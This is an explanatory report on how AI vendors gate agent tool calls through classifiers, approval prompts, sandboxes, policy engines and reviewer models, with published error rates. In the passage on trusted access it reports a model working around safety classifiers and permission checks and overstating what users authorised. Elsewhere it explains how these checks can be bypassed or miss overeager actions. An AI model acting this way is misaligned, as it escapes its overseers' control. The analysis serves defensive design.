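| Anthropic's fallback | The substitute's name and usually a notice of the switch | None listed |
| OpenAI's biology and cyber checks | A response that stops or never appears | None described |
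| Gemini's fixed blocks | A finish reason | None listed |

The Anthropic entries are based on Anthropic's guide as of November 2026, and the OpenAI entry is based on a system card that OpenAI last updated on 29 September 2026.

### Should vendors return a score?

The case for withholding scores is that they would help people look for gaps in the safeguard. Someone who saw a score after every attempt could tell whether changing a request had brought it closer to getting through. They would learn much less from a refusal alone.

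OpenAI's own tests offer some support. It let outside testers see which stage of the safeguards blocked a request, and reports that this helped them probe likely weak points "far more systematically" than ordinary access would have. OpenAI doesn't measure the advantage, and the testers saw the stage rather than a score, but a score would probably help at least as much.

Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get past its safeguards. It limits these charges to the three categories where it measures few false positives. This suggests that wrongful refusals are more common in the other two, `cyber` and `general_harms`, although Anthropic publishes no rates for any of the five.

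The lack of detail is a problem for users who have been wrongly blocked. The shop can infer from the label `bio` that the pesticide question was probably responsible, but not which sentence caused the refusal or whether a small change would fix it. The developer may have to try several wordings, which could look like an attempt to get past the classifier. Without the label, the developer may not know which part of a long conversation to examine, and has little to put in an appeal.

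Hidden safeguards are harder to justify. Fable 5 launched with a hidden restriction on help with AI development. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Anthropic told *Wired* two days later that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and promised to make the safeguard visible. Tech Jacks says the original safeguard silently switched users to Claude Opus 4.8, but the change log in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* suggests that this fallback came only with the update, so the hidden version may have worked differently. Either way, a researcher testing Fable 5 during those two days could have mistaken the safeguard's effect for a weakness in the model.

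Vendors therefore have good reason to withhold exact scores, but much less reason to hide that a block occurred, what subject it concerned or which model answered. They could also publish error rates for each category, which would help a shop choose a model without revealing to an attacker how close any request came to getting through.

### Trusted access

Anthropic loosens these restrictions for people and organisations it has vetted by giving them Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. Life scientists can apply for access through one programme, and Anthropic plans to offer the model to security professionals through another.

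OpenAI has comparable programmes for biology and cybersecurity. Its cyber programme offers an access level called Daybreak Blue, which greatly changes what Astra will do.

| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Write a test exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
| Carry out a simulated attack to test defences | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

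Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a wider test of advanced cyber tasks.

These results show that provider-run safeguards can restrict a whole area of capability. Anthropic reports a similar result for Fable 5.1, whose classifiers triggered so consistently in cybersecurity tests that the product performed almost exactly like its fallback, Opus 4.8.

### Does access to a capability give permission to act?

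Vetting a security researcher can establish who she is and whether her work is legitimate, but not whether the owner of a particular server has agreed to let her attack it. OpenAI lists stolen accounts and work outside an approved scope among the risks from trusted users.

The shop has the same problem when the former flatmate asks to cancel order 123. Claude would probably return an ordinary tool call, and the absence of a refusal would show only that the classifiers didn't stop the request.

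The caller can't rely on the model's own account of what the user has authorised either. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it can't verify. In fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored internally, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started helper agents with permission checks turned off. In some of the workarounds, the model overstated what the user had authorised.

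Among these provider-run checks, OpenAI's misalignment monitor for Astra comes closest to checking whether an agent has permission to act. It scans the agent's reasoning, actions and conversation for signs that the agent is exceeding the user's instructions, for example by deleting files without being asked. The monitor can pause or end a conversation, and some products let the user read an explanation and decide whether to continue. Businesses can receive alerts.

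But the monitor runs alongside the agent, and actions don't need its approval before they run (see "How do reviewer models decide whether an agent may act?"). OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI doesn't apply it to Astra in Chat Completions, and in Responses it can't automatically pause a conversation whose requests aren't persistently linked. If an agent in such a conversation deleted customer records without being asked, the shop might get an alert, but the agent could carry on with its next action.

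## Which fixed rules and human approvals decide whether a tool call runs?

A written rule, a technical boundary such as a sandbox, or a person can decide whether a tool call runs. The vendors sell all three kinds of control, mainly to developers, and most of these controls return a state such as "denied" or "awaiting approval" instead of a score. They come closer to checking permission than the filters and classifiers described so far, but only if the developer supplies the facts that permission depends on, such as who owns order 123.

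### Pausing before order 123 is cancelled

OpenAI demonstrates approvals in its Agents SDK with nearly the same request as the shop's customer makes: "Cancel order 123." The developer defines a tool called `cancel_order` and sets `needsApproval` to true. A run then goes as follows:

1. The model proposes a call to `cancel_order` with the number 123.
2. The SDK records an approval request instead of running the tool, and the run pauses.
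3. The result contains a list called `interruptions`, which holds the pending call, and a `state` object that stores where the run stopped.
4. The shop's application approves or rejects the call.
5. The application passes the state back to the SDK, which resumes the same run. If the answer was yes, the tool cancels the order.

The developer can check `interruptions` to see that a cancellation is waiting for an answer. This is the simplest kind of state that controls whether a call runs, and it includes no estimate of whether cancelling is safe or correct.

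The application can store the state and resume the run when the answer comes, even if that's the next morning. The SDK then continues with the call the model proposed the day before, so the shop's cancellation code should check that the order hasn't shipped since.

Whether a call needs approval can also depend on its arguments. OpenAI gives the example of an email tool that needs approval only when the subject contains the word "spam", and the shop could require approval only for orders above $200. An approver can set `alwaysApprove`, which covers every later call to the same tool in that run. Someone who approves the cancellation of order 123 this way also approves cancelling order 124 if the model later proposes it. Slack's *Governance and trust*, a guide for developers of workplace agents, puts "Allow once" beside "Always allow" and recommends asking for confirmation at first for every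 new capability.

Approvals cover more of a run than input guardrails, which check only the first agent's input. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a call that needs approval pauses the whole run, even if an agent further down the chain makes it. If a shop's reception agent hands a customer to the refunds agent, the shop still gets the request to approve the refunds agent's call.

### Who gives the approval?

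OpenAI leaves the choice of approver to the application. If the shop shows "Cancel order 123?" to whoever is typing, the former flatmate can click "yes", and the log will show an approved cancellation. Asking the person in the chat catches a model's misunderstanding of the request, but to catch an impostor, the shop would have to send the question to the account holder's phone or to an employee who can check the account.

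OpenAI's sample code prints "Approval required" and approves the call on the next line without waiting for a person to decide. The sample only needs to show the mechanism, but if a developer copied it unchanged, the tool would pause and then run every time.

Even the right approver may click through a prompt without reading it (see "How do reviewer models decide whether an agent may act?").

### Tool guardrails

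A tool guardrail is a function that the developer attaches to one tool, and it runs every time the model calls that tool. OpenAI lists three results the guardrail can return. `allow` lets the call continue, `rejectContent` skips the tool and returns a message instead, and `throwException` stops the run with an error. OpenAI's sample guardrail rejects any text that contains "sk-", the usual start of a secret OpenAI API key.

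The shop could write a guardrail for `cancel_order` that checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer. This would stop the flatmate from cancelling the order. The guardrail has to get the customer's identity from the shop's login system, because the flatmate can claim to be the account holder in the conversation.

For agents that do authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends checking the proposed target, the action, its arguments, the caller's identity and the time against the written scope of the job. At the shop, this would mean checking the order, the cancellation, the customer's account and the deadline for cancelling.

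A guardrail can also run after the tool and replace its output. This can keep another customer's address out of the conversation, but it can't undo what the tool has already done, such as cancelling an order.

Tool guardrails work only on function tools that the developer creates with the SDK. They don't cover tools that OpenAI hosts, or the built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and editing files. If the shop's agent could cancel orders through both `cancel_order` and a shell with access to the order database, the ownership check would cover only `cancel_order`. The shell and file-editing tools do have their own approval setting, `needs_approval`, as OpenAI notes in its Python guide.

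### Sandboxes in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, combines approvals with a sandbox. The operating system enforces the sandbox, which limits which files a program can change and whether it can reach the network. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox mode determines what a command can do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must ask for approval. The table shows how the two settings combine.

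| Sandbox mode and approval policy | Runs without asking | Codex asks about |
|---|---|---|
| `workspace-write` with `on-request` ("Auto") | Reading files; edits and commands in the project folder | Edits elsewhere; network access |
| `read-only` with `on-request` | Reading files | Edits, commands and network access |
| `read-only` with `never` | Reading files | Nothing; other actions are unavailable |
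| No sandbox and no approvals | Everything | Nothing |

Under the approval policy `never`, Codex doesn't ask for approval, and the sandbox determines whether an action is possible. The policy appears in both a very safe combination of settings and a very dangerous one.

Codex recommends Auto for folders under version control and read-only mode for other folders, probably because version control makes a bad edit easy to undo. Even in Auto, some project folders stay read-only, including `.codex` and `.git`, which holds the version history.

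A sandbox limits what a command can do without interpreting the command. If the network is off, a script can't send data to a website, whatever it was written to do. But the sandbox can't prevent mistakes within those limits. In Auto mode, Codex can delete the wrong file from the project folder without asking for approval.

Two switches control network access. One gives commands access to the network, and the other, `network_proxy`, restricts that access to a list of approved destinations. If only the first is on, commands can reach any address. If only `network_proxy` is on, the network stays off. If both are on, commands can't reach any outside destination until the developer adds one to the list, and a "deny" entry overrides an "allow" entry.

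Codex can log each decision as a `codex.tool_decision` event, which records whether the action was approved and whether the decision came from the configuration or the user. This logging is off by default.

Codex users can also send approval requests to a reviewer model through a feature called Auto-review. OpenAI warns that applications built on the Responses API or the Agents SDK don't automatically inherit it, so a developer who wanted the same review for the shop's assistant would have to build an equivalent.

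### Allow, ask and deny rules in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, checks each tool call against written rules. The same rules work in applications built with Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, so the shop could use them too. In the rules below, `shop` is the developer's name for a set of tools.

| Rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| Deny `mcp__shop__delete_customer` | Claude never sees the tool |
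| Ask `mcp__shop__cancel_order` | Someone must approve each cancellation |
| Allow `mcp__shop__*` | Claude can use the other shop tools freely |

The last rule also matches the first two tools, but Anthropic specifies that Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. A more specific rule gets no priority, so if an administrator denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers every command for Amazon's cloud, a narrower rule that allows `Bash(aws s3 ls)` has no effect.

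Claude Code enforces these rules in software, so they apply even if the model doesn't follow an instruction such as "never cancel an order without asking".

When no rule matches, the outcome depends on the permission mode. The mode that asks a person is called Manual on screen and `default` in the configuration file, but most sessions no longer start in it. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code start in auto mode from version 2.1.283, and a reviewer model then handles most of the calls that would otherwise need a person. Anthropic says deny rules and explicit ask rules still come first, so the ask rule above would still produce a prompt. Applications built with the SDK do start in `default` mode as of version 2.1.302, and in those applications Claude Code denies a call that needs approval unless the developer has provided a way to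 approve it.

One way is a function called `canUseTool`, which the developer writes. Anthropic lists six steps that can settle a call:

1. Hooks, which are checks the developer writes to run before a tool call
2. Deny rules
3. Ask rules
4. The permission mode
5. Allow rules
6. `canUseTool`

The order of the steps can cause a check to be skipped. Suppose the shop's developer puts the check for who owns an order in `canUseTool`, and also adds `cancel_order` to the list of allowed tools, believing Claude can't use it otherwise. The allow rule approves every cancellation at step 5, so the ownership check never runs. Anthropic warns that checks in `canUseTool` are "silently bypassed" for allowed tools and recommends a hook instead, because hooks run for those calls too.

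An answer to a permission prompt can also become a rule. If a developer approves the command `npm test` with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule that allows the command in future sessions in that repository. Permission to edit a file lasts only until the session ends.

A mod, which is a kind of add-on, can approve a call that a deny rule blocks. By default, it can't do this if the machine has centrally managed settings or the user is logged in through a Team or Enterprise plan.

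Rules for shell commands match the text of the command, so a rule may catch the usual way of calling a program but miss others. Anthropic therefore says that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". In Manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval when it can't parse a command. Similarly, a rule against reading a file covers Claude's own file tools and common commands, but not a Python script that opens the file itself.

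Claude Code's optional sandbox covers that script. According to a University of Vermont guide for staff and students, updated in August 2026, the operating system enforces the sandbox on shell commands and every program they start. But the sandbox doesn't govern Claude's built-in tool for reading files, so someone who wants to keep a file private from the agent needs both controls.

### Tools connected through MCP

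The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting assistants to outside tools and data. A payments company could run an MCP server that offers a refund tool, and the shop could connect its assistant to that server. The shop wouldn't have written the tool and might not know exactly what it does, so the vendors provide separate approval settings for MCP.

In OpenAI's SDK, the developer can set `require_approval` to "always" or "never" for a server, and OpenAI suggests "never" for trusted servers. Even with "always", a person may not review the call. According to OpenAI, the developer can add a function that answers the approval request in code, and the run then continues without a pause.

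Claude Code's allow rules for MCP tools have to name a particular server. A rule that denies `mcp__*` blocks every MCP tool, but Claude Code ignores a rule that allows `mcp__*`, so a developer can't approve the tools of all future servers at once. A company can also require approval for individual tools that its staff connect through claude.ai, and Claude Code then prompts for that approval even in the mode that skips most other prompts.

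Codex relies partly on a tool's labels to decide whether to ask for approval. It always asks if the tool is labeled "destructive", even if it is also labeled read-only. This is a cautious way to handle contradictory labels, but it doesn't help if the refund tool's author left out the destructive label. The shop would be safer with its own rule for that tool.

### A refund limit in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

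AgentCore is Amazon's platform for running agents, and its policy engine moves the rules out of the agent altogether. The agent calls its tools through a gateway, and the engine checks each call there before the tool receives it. Developers write the policies in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. The example in AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* is a single `permit` policy with four parts:

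| Part | What it refers to | Condition in the example |
|---|---|---|
| `principal` | The caller | None |
| `action` | The tool | It must be the refund tool |
| `resource` | The gateway | It must be the one the developer names |
| `when` | The tool's inputs | `context.input.amount < 1000` |

In AWS's tests, the engine permits a refund of $500 and denies one of $2,000. It would also deny exactly $1,000.

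The engine refuses everything that no policy permits, and a `forbid` policy overrides any number of `permit` policies:

allowed = (at least one `permit` matches) and (no `forbid` matches)

The policy gives the same call the same answer every time, and nothing the customer or the model writes can change the limit. But it puts no condition on `principal`, and the tutorial turns off authentication for simplicity, so anyone who can reach the gateway could request a $500 refund. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says that policies can use the caller's identity as well as the tool's inputs, so a better policy could restrict who requests refunds. The tutorial's policy also checks each call separately, so it would permit three $500 refunds for the same purchase, and it would permit a refund of −$500 because that is less than $1,000.

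Developers can also describe a rule in English, such as "Only allow refunds under 1000 dollars", and have AWS translate it into Cedar. AWS then checks whether the result is too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. The shop should still read the translated rule, since the checks can't determine whether the owner meant $1,000 per refund or per customer.

A policy can be in place without being enforced. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two settings, one for an individual policy and one for the whole engine.

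| | Engine set to `ENFORCE` | Engine set to `LOG_ONLY` |
|---|---|---|
| Policy set to `ACTIVE` (default) | Enforced | Logged only |
| Policy set to `LOG_ONLY` | Logged only | Logged only |

The guide lists `ENFORCE` as the engine's default, but AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* marks the setting as required, so developers who use the API have to set it explicitly.

AWS's sample output lists a policy with an `enforcementMode` of `LOG_ONLY` and a `status` of `ACTIVE`. The status seems to mean only that the policy exists and is ready, but a manager who saw `ACTIVE` on a dashboard could think the policy was blocking tool calls.

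The shop could make the opposite mistake with the refund policy. If it sets that policy to `LOG_ONLY` to try it out, while the engine is enforcing and no other policy permits refunds, the engine will deny every refund, including the one for $500. This happens because a policy in `LOG_ONLY` can't permit anything, and the engine denies any call that no policy permits. To test a `permit` policy without disruption, the shop would have to set the whole engine to `LOG_ONLY`.

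The test mode is simpler for a policy that forbids something. An AWS metric called `LogOnlyDecisionFlips` counts the requests whose outcome the policy would have changed. If the count stays at zero for a few weeks of normal traffic, enforcing the policy probably won't block legitimate requests.

Cedar policies in AgentCore can also depend on a confidence score. AWS gives the example of a policy that forbids a call if a content filter detects violence with confidence above 0.7. The rule is fixed, but its decisions are only as accurate as the filter's score (see "Should permission to act depend on a confidence score?").

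### Confirmation signals from Google and Microsoft

Written rules are harder to apply to an agent that operates a computer screen, because its tool calls contain little information. Google's Computer Use tool, still a preview, lets a Gemini model work from screenshots and request actions such as a click at position (60, 100). The calls for clicking "Cancel order" and "Track order" differ only in their coordinates. Newer Gemini models add a sentence about the purpose of each click, but the model writes that sentence itself.

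Google runs a safety system that classifies each action as allowed, blocked or in need of confirmation. It uses seven written categories, including financial transactions, sending messages, creating accounts and accepting legal terms. When an action needs confirmation, the call contains a `safety_decision` with the value `require_confirmation` and a short explanation. The application should ask the user and, if the user agrees, send back `safety_acknowledgement` with the result. The user therefore makes the final decision only on actions the classifier flags, and it could miss one, such as the click that cancels an order.

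Developers can turn off some categories, but Google calls this a preference because the model may still request confirmation. Detection of hidden instructions in screenshots is off until the developer turns it on.

Google returns a `safety_decision` field, but the developer's own code performs the click, so the action goes ahead if that code ignores the field. Google's main sample for executing actions doesn't check it. A later sample does, but its confirmation function, like OpenAI's approval loop, returns "continue" without waiting for a user.

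Microsoft's guardrails in Foundry can stop an agent's tool call, but they don't check who owns order 123. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents with little code, has offered a simpler setting on each tool that makes the agent ask the user before using it. The agent would ask in the chat, so the flatmate would be the one to answer.

### The gates compared

| Gate | What it checks | Who decides | If no rule matches | If something goes wrong | State returned |
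|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK approvals | Calls to tools marked for approval | The application or a person | The tool runs | Without an answer, the run stays paused | `interruptions` and a resumable state |
| OpenAI tool guardrails | Arguments and results of function tools | The developer's code | The tool runs | A rejection skips the tool or stops the run | `allow`, `rejectContent` or `throwException` |
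| Codex sandbox and approvals | File changes, commands and network access | The operating system, then the user | Actions inside the sandbox run; Codex asks about others | The sandbox blocks what nobody approves | A prompt; optional log of decisions |
| Claude Code rules | Tool names, commands, paths and websites | Written rules, then a person, the developer's code or a reviewer model | Depends on the mode; SDK applications deny calls that need approval | In Manual mode, Claude Code asks about commands it can't parse | Run, prompt or denial |
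| AgentCore Policy | Caller, tool and inputs at the gateway | Cedar policies | Denied | AWS rejects an invalid policy at deployment | Allowed or denied, in logs and metrics |
| Google Computer Use | Each action on the screen | Google's safety system, then the user | The action is allowed | The developer's code has to stop the action | `safety_decision` with an explanation |

The default matters most when the developer forgets to write a rule for a tool. If the shop adds a tool for changing delivery addresses and writes no rule for it, OpenAI's SDK will run it as soon as the model calls it, while AgentCore will refuse the call and the developer will notice at the first test. Refusing by default takes more work because every useful tool needs a policy, but the mistakes it causes are easier to find.

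### Other routes and permitted mistakes

AgentCore checks only the calls that pass through its gateway. If the shop also gives its agent a password for the payment system, the agent can issue a $2,000 refund without the policy engine receiving the request. The shop can remove this direct access, for example by storing the password where only the refund tool can use it.

Narrow permissions can still allow harmful calls. In auto mode, Claude Code applies a specific allow rule without sending the call to the reviewer model, and Anthropic warns that this can let through a destructive argument that whoever wrote the rule didn't anticipate. The `classifyAllShell` setting sends almost all shell commands to the reviewer instead, which delays each one.

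Fixed rules can't catch a call that is permitted but wrong. Suppose a customer with two open orders asks to cancel order 123, and the model tries to cancel order 132 instead. She owns both orders, the amounts are below the limit, and the tool works normally, so every fixed check passes. A confirmation prompt might catch the mistake, but "Cancel order 132?" is easy to misread. She is much more likely to notice the wrong order if the prompt is "Cancel the blue teapot, $35, arriving Thursday?"

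## How do reviewer models decide whether an agent may act?

A reviewer model compares an agent's proposed action with both the user's request and a written list of dangerous actions, then approves or denies it. It can therefore catch some mistakes that fixed rules miss, such as an attempt to cancel order 132 when the customer asked to cancel order 123.

The two best-documented examples are auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Auto-review in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In both, a model makes most of the decisions that a person would otherwise make by clicking "approve".

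### Which calls auto mode reviews

Many of Claude Code's actions never reach the reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, Claude can read and search files without review because doing so changes nothing. It can also edit files in the project folder without review, since the developer can inspect and undo those changes through version control. Claude Code also checks the user's own permission rules before it calls the classifier (see "Which fixed rules and human approvals decide whether a tool call runs?"). The classifier reviews most of the remaining actions, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, changes outside the project folder and the launch of helper agents.

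Auto mode suspends allow rules that would leave the classifier with almost nothing to check. An example is a rule that allows every Python command, since a Python script can do nearly anything, including deleting files or sending data. Auto mode restores these rules when the user switches to another mode. Narrow rules, such as one that allows `npm test`, stay in force.

A person still has to approve a few actions. If Claude tries to delete the user's home directory with the `rm` command, Claude Code shows a prompt in the terminal with a two-minute countdown and denies the command if nobody answers. Claude Code also asks the first time Claude tries to read a file outside the working folders. The maker of an outside tool can mark it as needing the user's consent, which auto mode can't give.

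### A fast answer, then a slower one

The classifier first outputs a single token, "yes" to block the action or "no" to allow it, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the output is "no", the action runs. If it is "yes", the classifier processes the same text again with an instruction to reason carefully, then either allows the action or confirms the block. Most actions pass the fast first stage, so Claude Code spends time on reasoning only for the actions that stage flags.

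The classifier reads the user's messages, Claude's tool calls and `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions for the project. Claude Code removes Claude's explanations from the classifier's input, so Claude can't get approval by writing that "the user implicitly approved this earlier". It also removes the results of tool calls, because a web page or file could contain hostile instructions. A separate probe scans those results before Claude reads them and adds a warning if something looks suspicious.

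Without this text, the classifier can lack information it needs. Suppose a developer at the shop tells Claude to cancel "my import job", and Claude looks up the running jobs and picks number 481. The classifier receives the command to cancel job 481 but not the list Claude took the number from, so it can't determine whether the job belongs to the developer.

Anthropic tested the classifier with different inputs. When it also read Claude's messages and the tool results, it was worse at recognising overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

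### What counts as the user's permission

The classifier's instructions treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic gives the order in which the rules apply:

1. Hard-deny rules block an action whatever the user has said. The built-in one covers sending private data to outsiders.
2. Soft-deny rules block risky actions that a user might legitimately want, such as a force push, which can overwrite a shared project's history.
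3. Allow rules make exceptions to the soft-deny rules.
4. An explicit request from the user clears a remaining soft block, but only if it describes the exact action.

The instruction "force-push this branch" authorises a force push, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. According to Anthropic, "you can force-push" isn't enough either, because it doesn't name a branch. An approval covers one action unless the user makes clear that it also applies to later ones.

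Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user withdraws the instruction, even if Claude concludes that the reason for it no longer applies. But when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space, it can drop the message containing the limit. A deny rule avoids this problem.

This procedure is much closer to a permission check than a harm filter is, because it compares an action with what somebody has permitted. However, it infers that permission from the user's words and doesn't verify who wrote them. If the shop built its assistant with Anthropic's Agent SDK and turned on auto mode, the classifier would probably allow the former flatmate's "Cancel order 123" because it is a direct and specific request. The shop would still need a rule that checks who owns the order.

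Helper agents create a similar difficulty inside Claude Code. When Claude delegates a task, its instructions take the place of the user's message in the helper's conversation, so the user appears to have authorised all of them. The classifier therefore checks the task before Claude hands it over, while the original request is still visible. It then reviews the helper's actions as they happen, and the helper's work and report at the end. If the final review finds a problem, Claude still receives the report, with a warning at the top.

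### After a denial

After a denial, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer way to finish the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Once the user approves an action, auto mode resumes. Users can't change these limits.

When Claude Code runs unattended, it may have nobody to ask. At launch, it ended the run once the limit was reached. By November 2026, Anthropic had changed this so that Claude continues with the rest of the task without running the blocked action.

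Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. For example, if the shop keeps its software packages on an internal server that nobody has listed as trusted, the classifier may block every attempt to use it.

Claude Code denies the action if the check fails and returns no usable answer, but the OpenAI Guardrails library by default lets a message through when a check can't run.

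### How often auto mode errs

Anthropic published error rates for both stages when it described the design.

| Test | Actions | Error rate, fast stage alone | Error rate, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, from employees' real work | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions allowed, from real sessions | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks allowed, from generated examples | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

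The slower stage reviews only what the fast stage flags, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the fast stage missed. Out of 10,000 harmless calls, the fast stage would block about 850, and the slower stage would clear all but about 40 of those. With the slower stage added, the share of overeager actions that got through more than doubled.

A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions is about 9 misses. For so small a sample, a 95% confidence interval can be calculated with Wilson's formula:

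(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 9/52, *n* = 52 and *z* = 1.96, the interval for the true miss rate runs from 9% to 30%. The same formula gives 0.3% to 0.5% for the harmless calls, a much narrower range because there were 10,000 calls. The miss-rate calculation assumes a single run with 9 misses, but Anthropic may have averaged several runs, since the fast stage's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52.

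The interval also doesn't account for errors in how Anthropic chose the examples. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee denied the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time. It now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, so its error rates may have changed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly counted it as authorised. For example, it counted a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as consent to a force push. In other cases, it counted approval of a similar earlier action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that fixed the problem without doing more harm than good.

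False alarms are rare per call but add up over a session. The software company Gusto found at least one denial in about 10% of its session transcripts. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. That may be right, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. If the false positive rate is 0.4% and errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block passes 10% after 27 harmless reviewed calls.

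Anthropic and OpenAI have also tested their reviewers against deliberate attacks, and both found that the reviewers could make mistakes.

### From preview to default

Auto mode began as an optional research preview for Team plan customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Enterprise and API customers still had to turn it on themselves, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

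By 24 November, auto mode was the built-in default in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan, for users with a recent version of Claude Code. However, sessions start in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. People who have chosen another default can keep it.

On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The November guide confirms the default only for the terminal and VS Code, so people using other Claude apps may need to check which mode their session is in.

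The published tests cover only Claude Code. In the other apps, Claude may be sending email or changing a calendar instead of running shell commands, so the 0.4% and 17% figures may not apply there.

### Auto-review at the edge of the Codex sandbox

When Codex requests permission to act outside its sandbox, for example to edit a file elsewhere or reach a blocked website, Auto-review has a separate agent review the request. It doesn't check what Codex does inside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, turning the feature on only changes who answers requests that would otherwise wait for a person, and doesn't widen the sandbox.

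Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Auto-review approved | 713 |
| Auto-review denied | 7 |
| Codex continued in a safer way after a denial | 4 |
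| Codex stopped and asked the user after a denial | 3 |

With Auto-review, Codex stopped for a person only three times, whereas manual approval would have required a person to answer 720 prompts. The reviewer denied about 1% of the requests it saw, or 0.07% of all actions, so OpenAI can report an approval rate of either 99% or 99.93%. Neither rate shows how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

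To measure how often auto-review missed dangerous actions, Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic examples of overeager behaviour, such as unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. Auto-review denied 90.3% of them and missed 9.7%. This result isn't comparable with auto mode's 17% miss rate, because Anthropic's 52 actions came from real sessions. On Anthropic's own synthetic examples, auto mode missed 5.7%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of examples behind the 90.3%, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for it.

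Auto-review approved 99.1% of the real requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. If all those human approvals were right, its false positive rate was 0.9%. But some approvals were probably careless, so some denials counted as errors may have been the better decision.

OpenAI's reviewer reads more than Anthropic's. It gets the user's messages, Codex's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and their results, and it can look up missing facts without changing anything. In the import job example, it could see the list that number 481 came from and might detect that the job belongs to somebody else. But it also reads more text that could mislead it, including the agent's own account of its work. Anthropic's tests favoured giving the reviewer less to read, but they used Anthropic's model and its small set of overeager actions, so the result may not carry over to OpenAI's reviewer.

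After a denial, Codex receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the current turn. The user can type `/approve` and select a denied action for Codex to retry once. Auto-review checks the retry too, taking the user's approval into account, but can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

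### How carefully do people approve?

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's first article on auto mode, and 97% according to its August announcement. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. If 99 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 of them. Auto-review approves a larger share of requests than Claude Code's users do.

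Anthropic has better evidence that people pay little attention to these prompts. When Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual commands. Part of this gap must come from the difference in what users are asked to approve, since a user can reject a safe plan because she wants the work done differently.

Many users also avoid the permission prompts. By June 2026, 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users let Codex run any command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox. Without a reviewer model, these users' agents would often act unreviewed.

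Anthropic's most direct comparison is a study of 1,053 paid testers hired through a research company. Each tester worked on coding tasks with Claude Code in a test environment. During the session, the research company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode. Anthropic reports five of the counts below, and the other four follow by subtraction.

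| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Having both a tester and auto mode check every command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, hardly more than auto mode alone.

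The artificial setting probably lowered the testers' score. They weren't working on their own projects, so a wrong approval wouldn't harm them, whereas a developer whose own customer database is at risk has more reason to read the command. They also knew they were being evaluated but not that the prompts were the test, and may have concentrated on the coding. Anthropic sells the product that did better in the comparison. The comparison used only dangerous commands, so there is no false positive rate to compare with the 89%.

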